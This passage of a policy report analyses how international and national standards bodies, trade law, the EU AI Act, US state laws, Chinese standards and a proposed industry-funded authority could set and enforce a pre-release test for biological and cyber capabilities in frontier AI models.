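Developers release major models every few months. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes how OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced comparable models in early 2025. Within months, OpenAI and Anthropic had released models that performed far better than their predecessors, and DeepSeek then released an update that nearly caught up. The pace did not slow in 2026. If a developer releases a major model every four to six months, it will release between six and nine in 38 months, the time SC 42 spent on 42001.

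Revisions are not much quicker. Companies began selling chatbots based on large language models in late 2022. SC 42 started an amendment to add generative AI to its terminology standard at least about a year later, and was still working on it in mid-2025. In April 2024, the committee set a target of publishing an amendment to another document in October 2026, 30 months later (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). Definitions are among the easiest things for a committee to agree on, so an amendment to a release threshold is unlikely to be faster.

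The committee's plans for new testing standards are also slow. The 36-month programme in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's 2025 plan includes a standard for testing machine-learning systems that stop learning after training. Such systems are simpler to test than those that keep learning, and they include systems far less capable than frontier models.

### Why do committees delay?

Some delay is useful because experts find better designs while they argue. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010 manuscript, journal article 2012), Simcoe tried to measure the delay caused by members holding out for their own technology.

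In Simcoe's model, each member of a committee sponsors a design. The designs improve over time, and the committee adopts one only when everybody accepts it. A member whose design has lost accepts the winner's if

π + γb ≥ βV

Here π is what the losing member still gains from the standard, and b is a concession the winner offers, such as a technical compromise or a cheap patent licence. A share γ of the concession's value reaches the loser. V is the value of continuing to bargain, and β reduces it to account for the loss from waiting.

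Suppose a committee has two members and continuing to bargain is worth 8 to each. The standard would be worth 11 to the winner and 6 to the loser. If concessions keep their full value, the winner can give up 2, which brings the loser up to 8, and still have 9, so the loser accepts. If concessions lose half their value, the winner has to give up 4 and is left with 7. It then prefers to keep bargaining, although the standard is worth 17 to the two members together and continuing is worth only 16. In the model, committees take too long only when winning is worth more than losing and concessions are inefficient.

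Simcoe tested this on the IETF, using 2,601 drafts submitted to 249 working groups between 1993 and 2003, as the internet commercialized. Simcoe measured commercial interest by the share of company domains among the email addresses on each group's mailing list, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. The comparison group was documents that the IETF publishes for information or experiment. These go through the same review but get no endorsement, so people have little reason to block them.

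Standards took 774 days on average, and unendorsed documents took 595. Each percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, beyond any effect on unendorsed documents. Companies' share of participation rose by about 30 points in the 1990s, which implies about eight months of extra delay for a typical standard. Other statistical methods gave estimates of 4 to 12 days per point. The effect was strongest in areas close to commercial products, such as internet applications, and weak in routing.

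The mechanism probably applies to AI committees too, since companies with more at stake have more reason to hold out. The 7.8-day figure does not transfer, however, because the decision rules differ. The IETF has no national votes, and a chair decides when a group has reached "rough consensus". In SC 42, a two-thirds majority can outvote a company that holds out. The ITU's process for regulatory texts, in which one government can block approval, is closer to the model's unanimity rule, but Simcoe's data include no member governments with a veto.

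A bigger difference is that everyone in an IETF working group eventually wants a standard, because their products have to connect, so delay hurts them all. A developer that dislikes a release rule loses nothing if the committee never agrees, so it has a strong reason to keep bargaining, and there may be no concession large enough to win its agreement. In SC 42 it would only have to hold out until the project overran its time limit and lapsed.

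Simcoe also found that standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer than others, again relative to the comparison group. The suggested reason is that these authors have little to trade, since they can't offer a patent licence or support in another committee. This may slow standards for testing dangerous capabilities if non-profits like SaferAI do much of the drafting.

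### What do the faster formats give up?

A Technical Specification needs only one ballot in SC 42, but it has less agreement behind it than a full standard. Competing specifications can cover the same subject, so developers could choose the one with the easier release test. The format doesn't guarantee speed either. In the year to September 2024, SC 42 began a series of specifications on functional safety, which covers the use of AI in safety-critical equipment. A year later, it still expected the main ballots to take up to 12 months and publication up to 36.

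An ITU focus group can write documents as detailed as its members like, but governments can still object once a study group takes up the documents.

NIST has tried to speed up the start of the process with "zero drafts". It gathers views from a wide range of people on a preliminary text, then passes the text to a formal standards committee. This gives the committee a text to start from and gives some influence to people who could never attend its meetings. They lose that influence once the committee takes over, however, and some civil society groups told Roberts and Ziosi that nothing short of full participation would give them a meaningful say. Zero drafts also don't shorten the later ballots.

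ISO and IEC's new adoption process is the fastest formal route to an international standard, but much of the drafting time is still spent outside that process. Roberts and Ziosi warned that the older fast routes risked "corporate capture" because they involved less scrutiny.

### Why do committees drift towards process?

SC 42 approved its project on 42001 two years before ChatGPT came out and published the standard a year after. Companies that build chatbots could still use it straight away, because its requirements don't depend on what a company's models can do. By contrast, ISO/IEC TS 12791, SC 42's specification on unwanted bias, was already out of date for frontier AI when it came out in October 2024. It covers systems that sort things into categories or predict numbers, and by then the most widely discussed systems wrote text. The specification may still be perfectly good for a model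 that ranks loan applications.

A committee that expects to spend three years on a text has good reason to prefer clauses that will still make sense when it finishes. Process requirements are also easier to agree on when experts disagree about methods, and auditors already know how to check them. Roberts and Ziosi trace ISO's move towards well-established problems to the 1990s and recommend that ISO continue it.

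The drift shows in SC 42's other work. ISO/IEC 5259-3, on managing data quality, states that it "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics". MLCommons specialises in measurement, but it is contributing to ISO/IEC 42003, which is guidance on implementing 42001. Its part explains where benchmarking fits into a system's life, from development to everyday use. SC 42 does write measurement standards when the methods are settled. Another part of the 5259 series, published in November 2024, defines ways to measure data quality.

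The biological and cyber rule could take either form. In this invented example, a new generation of models solves 95% of the test's written tasks and can also operate software by itself:

| | Process clause | Measurement clause |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The developer tests each new model for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, using methods suited to what the model can do. A named executive decides on release from the written results. | The developer gives each new model 200 written tasks, with ten attempts at each. It does not release a model that solves more than 60%. |
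| Effect on the new generation | Still applies, word for word. The developer ought to design harder tests, including some that use software. | Blocks every new model, dangerous or not, and doesn't measure what any of them can do with software. |
| What the committee must do | Nothing | Agree on new tasks and a new limit, and vote again |

When nearly every model gets nearly every task right, the test is "saturated" and can't distinguish a dangerous model from one that is only good at the test. The clause would then stop every release, so everyone would notice the problem. Developers would immediately ask the committee to raise or suspend the limit, long before it could agree on better tasks. At the ITU, a rule also discourages changes to a new text for about two years.

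The process clause could fail without anyone noticing. A developer might keep using last year's tasks and declare them suitable, and an auditor would struggle to prove otherwise. Process clauses can also go out of date. "Each new model" assumes that models arrive one at a time, but developers often update them continuously. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees worried that a certificate for such a system could lose its value soon after an auditor issued it.

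A better standard might combine the two by setting the process and the qualities of a good test, and referring to tasks that a smaller group of specialists keeps up to date. Roberts and Ziosi favour this kind of division, with formal standards for established problems and newer organisations for the detailed methods. SC 42 is closer than the ITU to being able to do this, because it has a testing series and a link with MLCommons. But whoever chose the tasks would also decide how strict the rule was, since a 60% limit is easy or hard to meet depending on the questions, so national bodies would have voted only on the less important part, the process and the qualities of a good test.

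### Does the early case for ISO and IEC still hold?

Cihon's 2019 report, written at the University of Oxford, was an early argument for using existing standards bodies to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Cihon compared SC 42 with IEEE, which was further ahead at the time, but expected SC 42 to matter more in the long run, mainly because governments already wrote ISO standards into their regulations. Cihon set the ITU aside in one paragraph because its scope had historically been narrower, but Ziegler included it in a survey of AI work at five standards bodies as of early 2019.

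The judgement on the ITU still holds for its published standards, but the new focus group on agentic AI could make that judgement out of date.

Cihon was also right that the existing committees mainly served other purposes: efficient markets at ISO and ethics at IEEE. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) made the same point five years later. SC 42 had published six standards by December 2020, according to ISO, and 40 by September 2025, but none of the 40 is a test for dangerous capabilities.

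The premise that has held up worst is that standards could keep pace with the technology. Cihon pointed out that ISO and IEEE have formal procedures for updating their standards as technology advances, and called international standards an "agile tool" in *AI & Global Governance* (July 2019). In the report, Cihon expected the earlier standards in IEEE's ethics series to need about another year, but one of them, IEEE 7003, needed about five more. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) concluded that existing standards are often abstract, were not designed for frontier AI, and are not updated fast enough. It recommends combining their systematic approach with the more specific ideas in developers' own safety frameworks, which did not exist when Cihon wrote.

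Cihon suggested that experts could develop some standards independently and transfer them to an international body later. That recommendation looks better now than it did then, and the American framework on frontier risks could follow that path. Cihon also predicted that safety standards for AI research would not appear unless researchers made a deliberate effort. ANSI invited them to begin in June 2026. If the framework takes as long as 42001 did, it will be ready in August 2029.

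## What would make the standard enforceable, and does the forum matter?

A standard from ISO, IEC or the ITU becomes binding only when someone with power over the developer, usually a government, requires it. For the biological and cyber rule, that requirement matters more than the choice between SC 42 and the ITU, because neither body can inspect a model or punish a release. The choice still matters somewhat, because some laws recognise only certain bodies' standards.

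An enforceable release rule needs someone to check compliance, with access to the model and ideally to the version without safeguards. It also needs a penalty that outweighs what the developer would lose by delaying release.

### Can trade law give a standard force?

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) is the main treaty that gives voluntary standards legal weight. Under Article 2.4, a government that regulates products must use relevant international standards as a basis for its rules, unless they would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective. Article 2.5 gives governments a further reason to follow international standards. If a regulation does so and serves one of the objectives the treaty lists, WTO judges presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless someone proves otherwise. Those objectives include national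 security and human health, so they cover biological and cyber risks.

The treaty binds governments, so a developer can't breach it. It also doesn't require governments to regulate, so an international release standard would create no duty under Article 2.4 for a country with no release law.

A dispute over canned sardines shows how the rule works. The European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO, reserved the name "sardines" for one species. An international food standard let sellers use the word for other species with a qualifier, as in "Peruvian sardines". Peru complained and won in 2002. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the standard could not have been a basis for Europe's regulation, because the two contradicted each other. The rule applied even though the regulation was older than the treaty. Europe also couldn't rely on one relevant part of the standard and ignore another.

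Suppose SC 42 published the weak version of the biological and cyber rule, under which developers run their own tests and may release a model above the limit after recording their reasons. If another country's law required outside testing and banned such releases, it would contradict the standard, and a developer's home government could complain. But the sardines ruling put the burden of proof on the complainant, so the home government would have to show that the weak standard was an effective and appropriate way to achieve the other country's objective. This would be difficult if that objective were a very low risk of an engineered epidemic, because the treaty lets each government choose its own objectives.

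A strict standard would therefore help regulators more than a weak one would hurt them. A weak standard could still do some harm before any dispute began, because a cautious ministry might drop a strict law to avoid being sued.

WTO enforcement is slow and political. Hart and Murrill (2021) explain in *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* that only governments can bring cases. The Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses can often block the result by appealing. The EU and China have joined a substitute appeals arrangement, but the United States has not.

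### Whose standards count as international?

The treaty does not list approved standards bodies, as the US Commerce Department's *What are International Standards?* points out. Instead, a WTO committee agreed in 2000 on six principles for writing international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries.

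These principles mattered in 2012, when Mexico challenged American rules on "dolphin-safe" tuna labels. Mexico relied on a standard from a regional dolphin conservation agreement. The Appellate Body refused to treat it as international because a standards body must be open to all WTO members at every stage of its work, and new countries could join this agreement only if the existing parties agreed by consensus to invite them. *Tuna* (2012), a commentary on the ruling, observes that the judges examined the "quality" of a standard closely before giving it such powerful legal effects. The Appellate Body also accepted that a body could qualify even if it had developed only one standard, so a new AI organisation would not need a long record.

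| Text containing the release rule | Would it probably count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ITU-T Recommendation | Yes | Membership is open to states worldwide |
| International Standard or Technical Specification from SC 42 | Yes | Membership is open to national bodies worldwide |
| Recommendation that WTSA adopts by a narrow vote | Probably | The sardines ruling did not require consensus, but its absence could weaken the case |
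| American framework from INCITS | No | It would be a national standard |
| Text from the Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not if its founders choose the members | The tuna ruling excluded a body that countries could join only by invitation |

A very literal judge might also doubt that the ITU and ISO are open to everyone, because Taiwan is a WTO member but belongs to neither. In practice, governments treat both as international bodies. The AI companies' new organisation could gain the same status for its text by getting SC 42 to adopt it.

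If WTSA adopted the release rule by 87 votes to 86, a government that voted against it might still have to use it as a basis for any later regulation of its own. But the government would have a good argument that a text nearly half the voting countries had rejected did not meet the principle of consensus.

These rules may not apply to most frontier models. The TBT Agreement covers goods, and a chatbot used through a website looks more like a service. The WTO's services treaty gives international standards a weaker role. Under that treaty, judges should consider them when assessing certain national requirements, but only in sectors that a government has agreed to open. A model inside a robot or a medical device is easier to treat as part of a good. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the TBT committee in 2021, which suggests it thought the TBT Agreement applied to at least some of the Act.

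Governments can also invoke security exceptions in the treaties on goods and services. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia decided it could review such claims, but the United States maintains that each government judges its own security needs. A country defending a release rule might not need the exception, since national security is already a legitimate objective under the TBT Agreement.

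### What can the European Union enforce?

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding version of the biological and cyber rule. Its duties on general-purpose models apply to any company that puts one on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and assess and reduce "systemic risks".

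The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. For an evaluation, it can request access to the model, including its source code, through a software interface or other technical means. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026, a year after the duties did.

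However, no harmonised standard specifies how to test these models. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet asked for one. It had asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment software, and they have missed two deadlines:

| Date | What happened to the standards for high-risk AI |
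|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requested them |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They missed the extended deadline |
| July 2026 | The EU postponed the legal duties that depend on them, partly because of the delay |
| October 2026 | The first one appeared, on quality management |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | The postponed duties are due to apply |

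*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced the postponement and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. This seems fair for the high-risk rules, since a later deadline doesn't help a committee agree. The duties on general-purpose models were not postponed. The amendment also gave the AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

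In place of a standard, developers can use the code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter explicitly covers biological and cyber risks, and requires signatories to define levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if it meets that test. In most cases they must also involve outside evaluators.

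The code requires a threshold but lets each developer propose where to set it. The AI Office can challenge a lenient choice, but it would have to do so without an agreed number to cite. A developer that follows the code can use it to show compliance, but only a harmonised standard would create a legal presumption of compliance.

That presumption would make a harmonised standard attractive to developers, but it could also make a bad standard dangerous. Suppose CEN and CENELEC wrote the weak version of the biological and cyber rule, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. A developer could follow it, release a risky model and claim the presumption, which the AI Office would then have to rebut. The Commission's main protection is that it can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law.

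SC 42 has an advantage in Europe. A 2012 EU regulation gives ISO, IEC and the ITU the same formal status as international standards bodies, but CEN and CENELEC have long-standing agreements with ISO and IEC that let them adopt each other's texts or develop them together. They have no similar arrangement with the ITU. If SC 42 finished a good test for dangerous capabilities, European committees could adopt it fairly directly, provided it satisfied the Act.

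In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest required free access to certain harmonised standards on toy safety, because they form part of EU law. The same reasoning would probably apply to a standard for AI models, so European committees would also have to keep the questions from a biological test out of the published text.

### What do American state laws require?

California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they approach incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Because developers only have to describe their approach to standards, one could probably comply by explaining that it had read the biological and cyber standard and preferred its own tests.

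The wording also applies regardless of forum, covering an ITU Recommendation, an SC 42 standard, the American framework and even a guide from an industry group. A developer can therefore choose the least demanding one and cite it truthfully.

California's law has more force once a developer makes a promise. If a developer's framework commits it to holding back any model that fails the test, and it releases one anyway, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be 3%.

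California also relies mostly on information that developers supply. They must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part, but may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to ZwillGen, a law firm. The law doesn't require the state to test the model. Developers' frameworks must also address catastrophic risks from internal use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A rule that applied only at public release would not cover those risks. Large developers must send regular summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's emergency services office.

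Most of these duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Lawfare. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a concern that companies could stay just below these limits. More efficient training could also produce a dangerous model under the computing limit without anyone trying to avoid the law. Standards may help fix this later, because from 2027 a state department must advise legislators on updating the law's scope, and its advice must reflect national and international standards, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

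New York's legislature originally passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act that would have required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The governor then agreed on amendments with legislators that brought the law much closer to California's and appear to have removed the release ban. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

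Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors will need criteria, and an agreed standard could supply them. But developers release major models every few months, so an annual audit can't replace a test before each release.

Americans for Responsible Innovation want a federal law that lets agencies start a formal standard-setting process and then require companies to follow the resulting standards. This would close a gap in California's law, which lets developers decline to use a standard even when one exists. The agency would face the same shortage of agreed test methods as any committee, but it could act on whichever methods were ready. Brookings argues that California's law already works as a national standard, because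 most major developers operate there and are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. If so, that national standard is mainly a requirement to publish.

### China's mandatory and recommended standards

Chinese law divides national standards into two classes. Mandatory standards, marked "GB", protect matters such as health, safety and national security. Companies may not sell or provide products or services that fail to meet them. Recommended standards, marked "GB/T", are voluntary unless a law or regulator relies on them. Because mandatory standards cover services as well as products, China would not have to decide whether an online model is a product.

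China has a mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025. Its security requirements for generative AI services are only a recommended standard, GB/T 45654, but they matter a great deal in practice. Companies use them to prepare for the security assessment and registration with the authorities that services must complete before launch if they could influence public opinion.

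GB/T 45654 builds on a technical document that is more precise than anything SC 42 has published on frontier safety. The document calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers should be acceptable. A model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. These tests mostly concern political content, discrimination and other unlawful material. They measure what a model says to ordinary users, so they reveal little about whether it could help an expert make a pathogen once someone had removed its safeguards.

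China could nevertheless enforce the biological and cyber rule before a public launch by adding a dangerous-capability test to registration or putting the test in a mandatory standard. The current rules apply to public services, so the government would have to extend them to cover models that a company uses only internally.

China could base a national standard on text from either ISO/IEC or the ITU. It adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a recommended national standard in 2024, and its companies are active in the ITU too. Chinese officials would decide whether the standard was mandatory (GB) or recommended (GB/T), and that decision would affect developers there far more than which international body wrote the text. China could also keep its own requirement if it lost an international vote, as it did with WAPI, its wireless security standard.

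### Customers, insurers and courts

Customers can enforce a standard without a regulator. A hospital or bank could refuse to buy a model unless an independent laboratory had tested it against the biological and cyber standard. Certification would make this easier, because each customer could ask for a certificate instead of running its own tests. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, this one would have to cover the specific model.

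Governments are the customers most likely to care about harm to outsiders. Under American law, federal agencies must already use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where practical, which favours standards from ANSI's system and SC 42. A contract could require the developer to give testers a version without safeguards, and let the agency cancel if the model failed the tests. A contractor that knowingly lied about compliance to get paid could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. But a developer that didn't want the contract could ignore these requirements and sell the same model to everyone else.

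Insurers have enforced safety standards before. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894, because they were paying for fires caused by faulty electrical equipment. Insurers could similarly charge an AI developer less if it passed a recognised test. But fires happen often enough for insurers to learn which equipment is dangerous, whereas the first AI-assisted epidemic could bankrupt an insurer. Some insurers are avoiding the risk instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

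Courts can use a voluntary standard to decide whether a company was negligent. In the United States, following an industry standard is usually evidence of reasonable care, and ignoring it is evidence of negligence, but neither settles the case. The best-known example is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 appeal over two barges that sank in a storm. The tugs towing them had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the tugs' owners liable, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A developer that followed the weak version of the biological and cyber rule could be found negligent for the same reason.

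The victim of an attack would still have to prove that a particular model contributed to it and that a proper test would have prevented the model's release. Damages also come after the harm, and a developer could not pay the damages from a large enough epidemic. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore deter the developer less than the scale of the harm would justify.

### Who would check the biological and cyber rule?

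| Route | Who checks | What the checker can examine | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO case | A panel, if a government complains | Laws and standards, but no model | A government changes its law or faces trade retaliation |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Documents and the model, including source code | Restriction, recall or a fine |
| California's SB 53 | The attorney general | The developer's framework, summaries and incident reports | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
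| Chinese registration | The internet regulator | The developer's assessment and the service itself | The service cannot launch |
| Contract | The customer or a laboratory | Whatever the contract allows | Cancellation or damages |
| Insurance | The insurer | What the developer agrees to show | A higher premium or no cover |
| Negligence | A court, after harm | Internal documents and expert evidence | Damages |

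China's registration system is the clearest example of a check before launch. The AI Office can act early if it knows about a risk, but the AI Act does not generally require models to be licensed. The other routes rely mainly on the fear of later consequences, which is poorly suited to preventing irreversible harm.

Enforcement also depends on someone finding out about a failure. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference report had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the other countries, outsiders might not learn that a developer had broken the release rule unless its model caused visible harm.

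The forum makes little difference to most of the enforcement routes in the table. A customer can write any document into a contract, and a judge can hear evidence about any respected standard. But SC 42 has the advantage in Europe and probably in American procurement. The ITU could have an advantage in countries where the telecom regulator also oversees AI, because the regulator's staff already know ITU texts and may have helped approve them.

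### What does aviation do differently?

The Chicago Convention of 1944 obliges governments to take international aviation standards seriously. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, issues the standards as annexes to the convention. An elected Council of 36 states adopts each standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard then takes effect unless a majority of all member states register disapproval, so states that don't respond help it pass.

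A state that can't or won't comply with a standard may opt out. Article 38 of the Convention requires it to tell ICAO how its own rules differ, within 60 days when ICAO amends a standard. Some states file these differences late or not at all. The procedure is still useful, because a state can stay in the system without accepting every rule, and the others can see where it falls short.

The consequences for falling short of ICAO's standards come mostly from other governments. Under Article 33, states must recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and crew, but only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. ICAO also audits how well states supervise their airlines. The United States and the EU make their own assessments and restrict airlines from countries that do badly. The American regulator downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, and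 Mexican airlines could not add new services to the United States until the regulator restored the rating in September 2023.

Under this system, each government would be responsible for testing its own developers' models against the biological and cyber rule. Other countries would accept the result if the tests met the international minimum, and could refuse the model if they didn't. Developers would then have a commercial reason to want a competent regulator at home, much as Mexican airlines did.

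A country can keep out an aircraft more easily than an AI model, because a plane has to land at an airport, where officials can stop it. A government can block a company's website and ban sales to local businesses, but it can't easily stop people from downloading a model whose weights are public, or stop a criminal abroad from using one. Restrictions would still hurt a developer that earned much of its revenue in the countries imposing them, so they would work best against large companies that sell access to their models.

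A system like this would need a treaty. The ITU could negotiate one because its members are governments, which already use it to negotiate binding rules on the radio spectrum. SC 42's members are national standards bodies, which can't commit their countries to recognise one another's tests or to accept audits. The ITU's members would first have to agree that frontier AI belonged in such a treaty, which the United States would probably oppose.

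A right to file differences might make the treaty easier to accept. For example, the United States could join and announce that it would not apply the release threshold. Its developers could keep releasing models above the threshold, but other governments would know that American approval did not mean a model was below it, and could require their own test before allowing the model into their markets.

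## Could another body, or several together, do it better?

Neither the ITU nor SC 42 can test a model. Most of the rival proposals made in 2026 start from testing, and would have the testers write the standard or at least work closely with whoever writes it. The proposals differ over whether the testers should answer to companies, national governments or a new international body.

### An authority funded by the industry

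In July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, proposed a new American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by fees from American brokerage firms, that writes and enforces rules for them. Its power comes from the law, which requires brokers that deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules.

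The new body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, and would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test them. At first, developers would voluntarily share each model up to 30 days before release. Once the method had been shown to work, every frontier model, including foreign models and those with public weights, would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write its own so that developers couldn't prepare for them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger grew.

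This design would pay for expertise that standards committees lack, and the body could replace a saturated test within months, whereas SC 42 took 38 months to write ISO/IEC 42001. The mandatory stage would come close to the strict version of the biological and cyber rule, though it wouldn't cover models that a developer uses only internally. Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide that the method worked, so developers that disliked the mandatory stage could keep arguing that it was too early to begin it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a federal agency that could block a release from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

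The White House considered a version of the FINRA plan. Bloomberg reported that the SEC would oversee the body, and Fortune (2026) noted that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push ahead with an AI safety organisation*, Li's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting.

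The three companies are now planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight. Stan reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There was no public sign of a launch by early December. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still offered only "a starting point" for shared safety standards.

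The Authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. In September the working group had not decided who could join, whether the Authority would run tests itself, or how it would share that work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The group was considering Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, for a senior post and Beth Barnes, founder of the evaluation non-profit METR, as a scientific adviser. According to Li, it had not yet approached everyone on its list.

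FINRA is effective because a broker can't leave it and keep dealing with the public. Without a law behind it, the Authority would lack that power, and a developer could stay out and lose nothing obvious. The first assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers. If the Authority adopted a 30-day review, the wait would be a sixth to a quarter of the four to six months between a developer's major releases. Members would lose sales to outsiders that didn't wait, so they would have good reason to keep the review short and the limit high.

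Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. Gomez has a business to protect, but whoever defines a frontier model also decides which companies have to pay for the tests. An agreement among rivals to delay their products could also break competition law, and they would have less legal protection without a regulator supervising them.

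Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants developers to advise on standards but not to write the rules that bind them. It argues that developers have weakened their own safety commitments over the past year.

Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, defends private standards in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, but would not let developers set them. Gadinis argues that almost every federal agency has answered to the White House since a Supreme Court ruling in June, and that an AI regulator would too. International accounting offers an alternative. In 1973 the profession's own bodies set up a committee in London to write accounting rules, and ran it as a club for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 it became a board of full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms and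 drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

This fits Lerner and Tirole's model, in which sceptical users push a sponsor towards a tougher body. But the change took 28 years and depended on a regulator willing to refuse. The United States also never adopted the international accounting rules, because it has its own similar board. That does little harm in accounting, but if every country except the United States required a frontier AI standard, the standard would leave out the home market of most of the developers it was written for.

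### Five problems with the FINRA model

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy examined the FINRA design in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, nine days after Hassabis published it. Nguyen used to be the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. They thought a FINRA-like body could be a reasonable choice, but identified five problems that its designers had not solved. SC 42 and the ITU would avoid only some of them:

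| Problem | How it would affect a FINRA-style body | Would SC 42 or the ITU avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Companies would fund the body that judges them, much as bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 crisis | Partly. Companies supply many of the experts, but national bodies or governments vote |
| National security | Its findings would be sensitive, and its early access to every leading model would attract spies | Partly. Neither would hold the models, but both would send drafts to rival countries |
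| Legitimacy | Allies might reject an American body that the industry funds, and the public might distrust one that ignores jobs and privacy | Mostly. Both are open to countries worldwide |
| Access and talent | Developers decide what testers may see, one release at a time, and employ much of the available talent | No |
| Measurement | Tests saturate, results leave out their uncertainty, and a certificate can't keep up with a model that changes | No |

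Every solution to the security problem has drawbacks. If intelligence agencies became too involved, the body could become an extension of them without the legal safeguards that apply to them. If they stayed out, the body might fail to examine dangerous capabilities, and the United States could first learn of them from an adversary.

To protect independence, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recommend that companies pay only for shared testing infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons, and not for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. This would deal with the worst conflict of interest, but a government or a foundation would then have to fund the definitions, which are the most contentious part of the work.

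### Standards from the national safety institutes

Government AI safety institutes already do some of this testing. Gadinis recounts that Britain's institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a general way around the model's safeguards), and published the result. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argued in 2024 that these institutes were well placed to help write standards because they have technical staff and a government mandate to work with other countries. It compared three possible groups: the countries that had signed the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety; a group led by the United States and China; and one open to every country.

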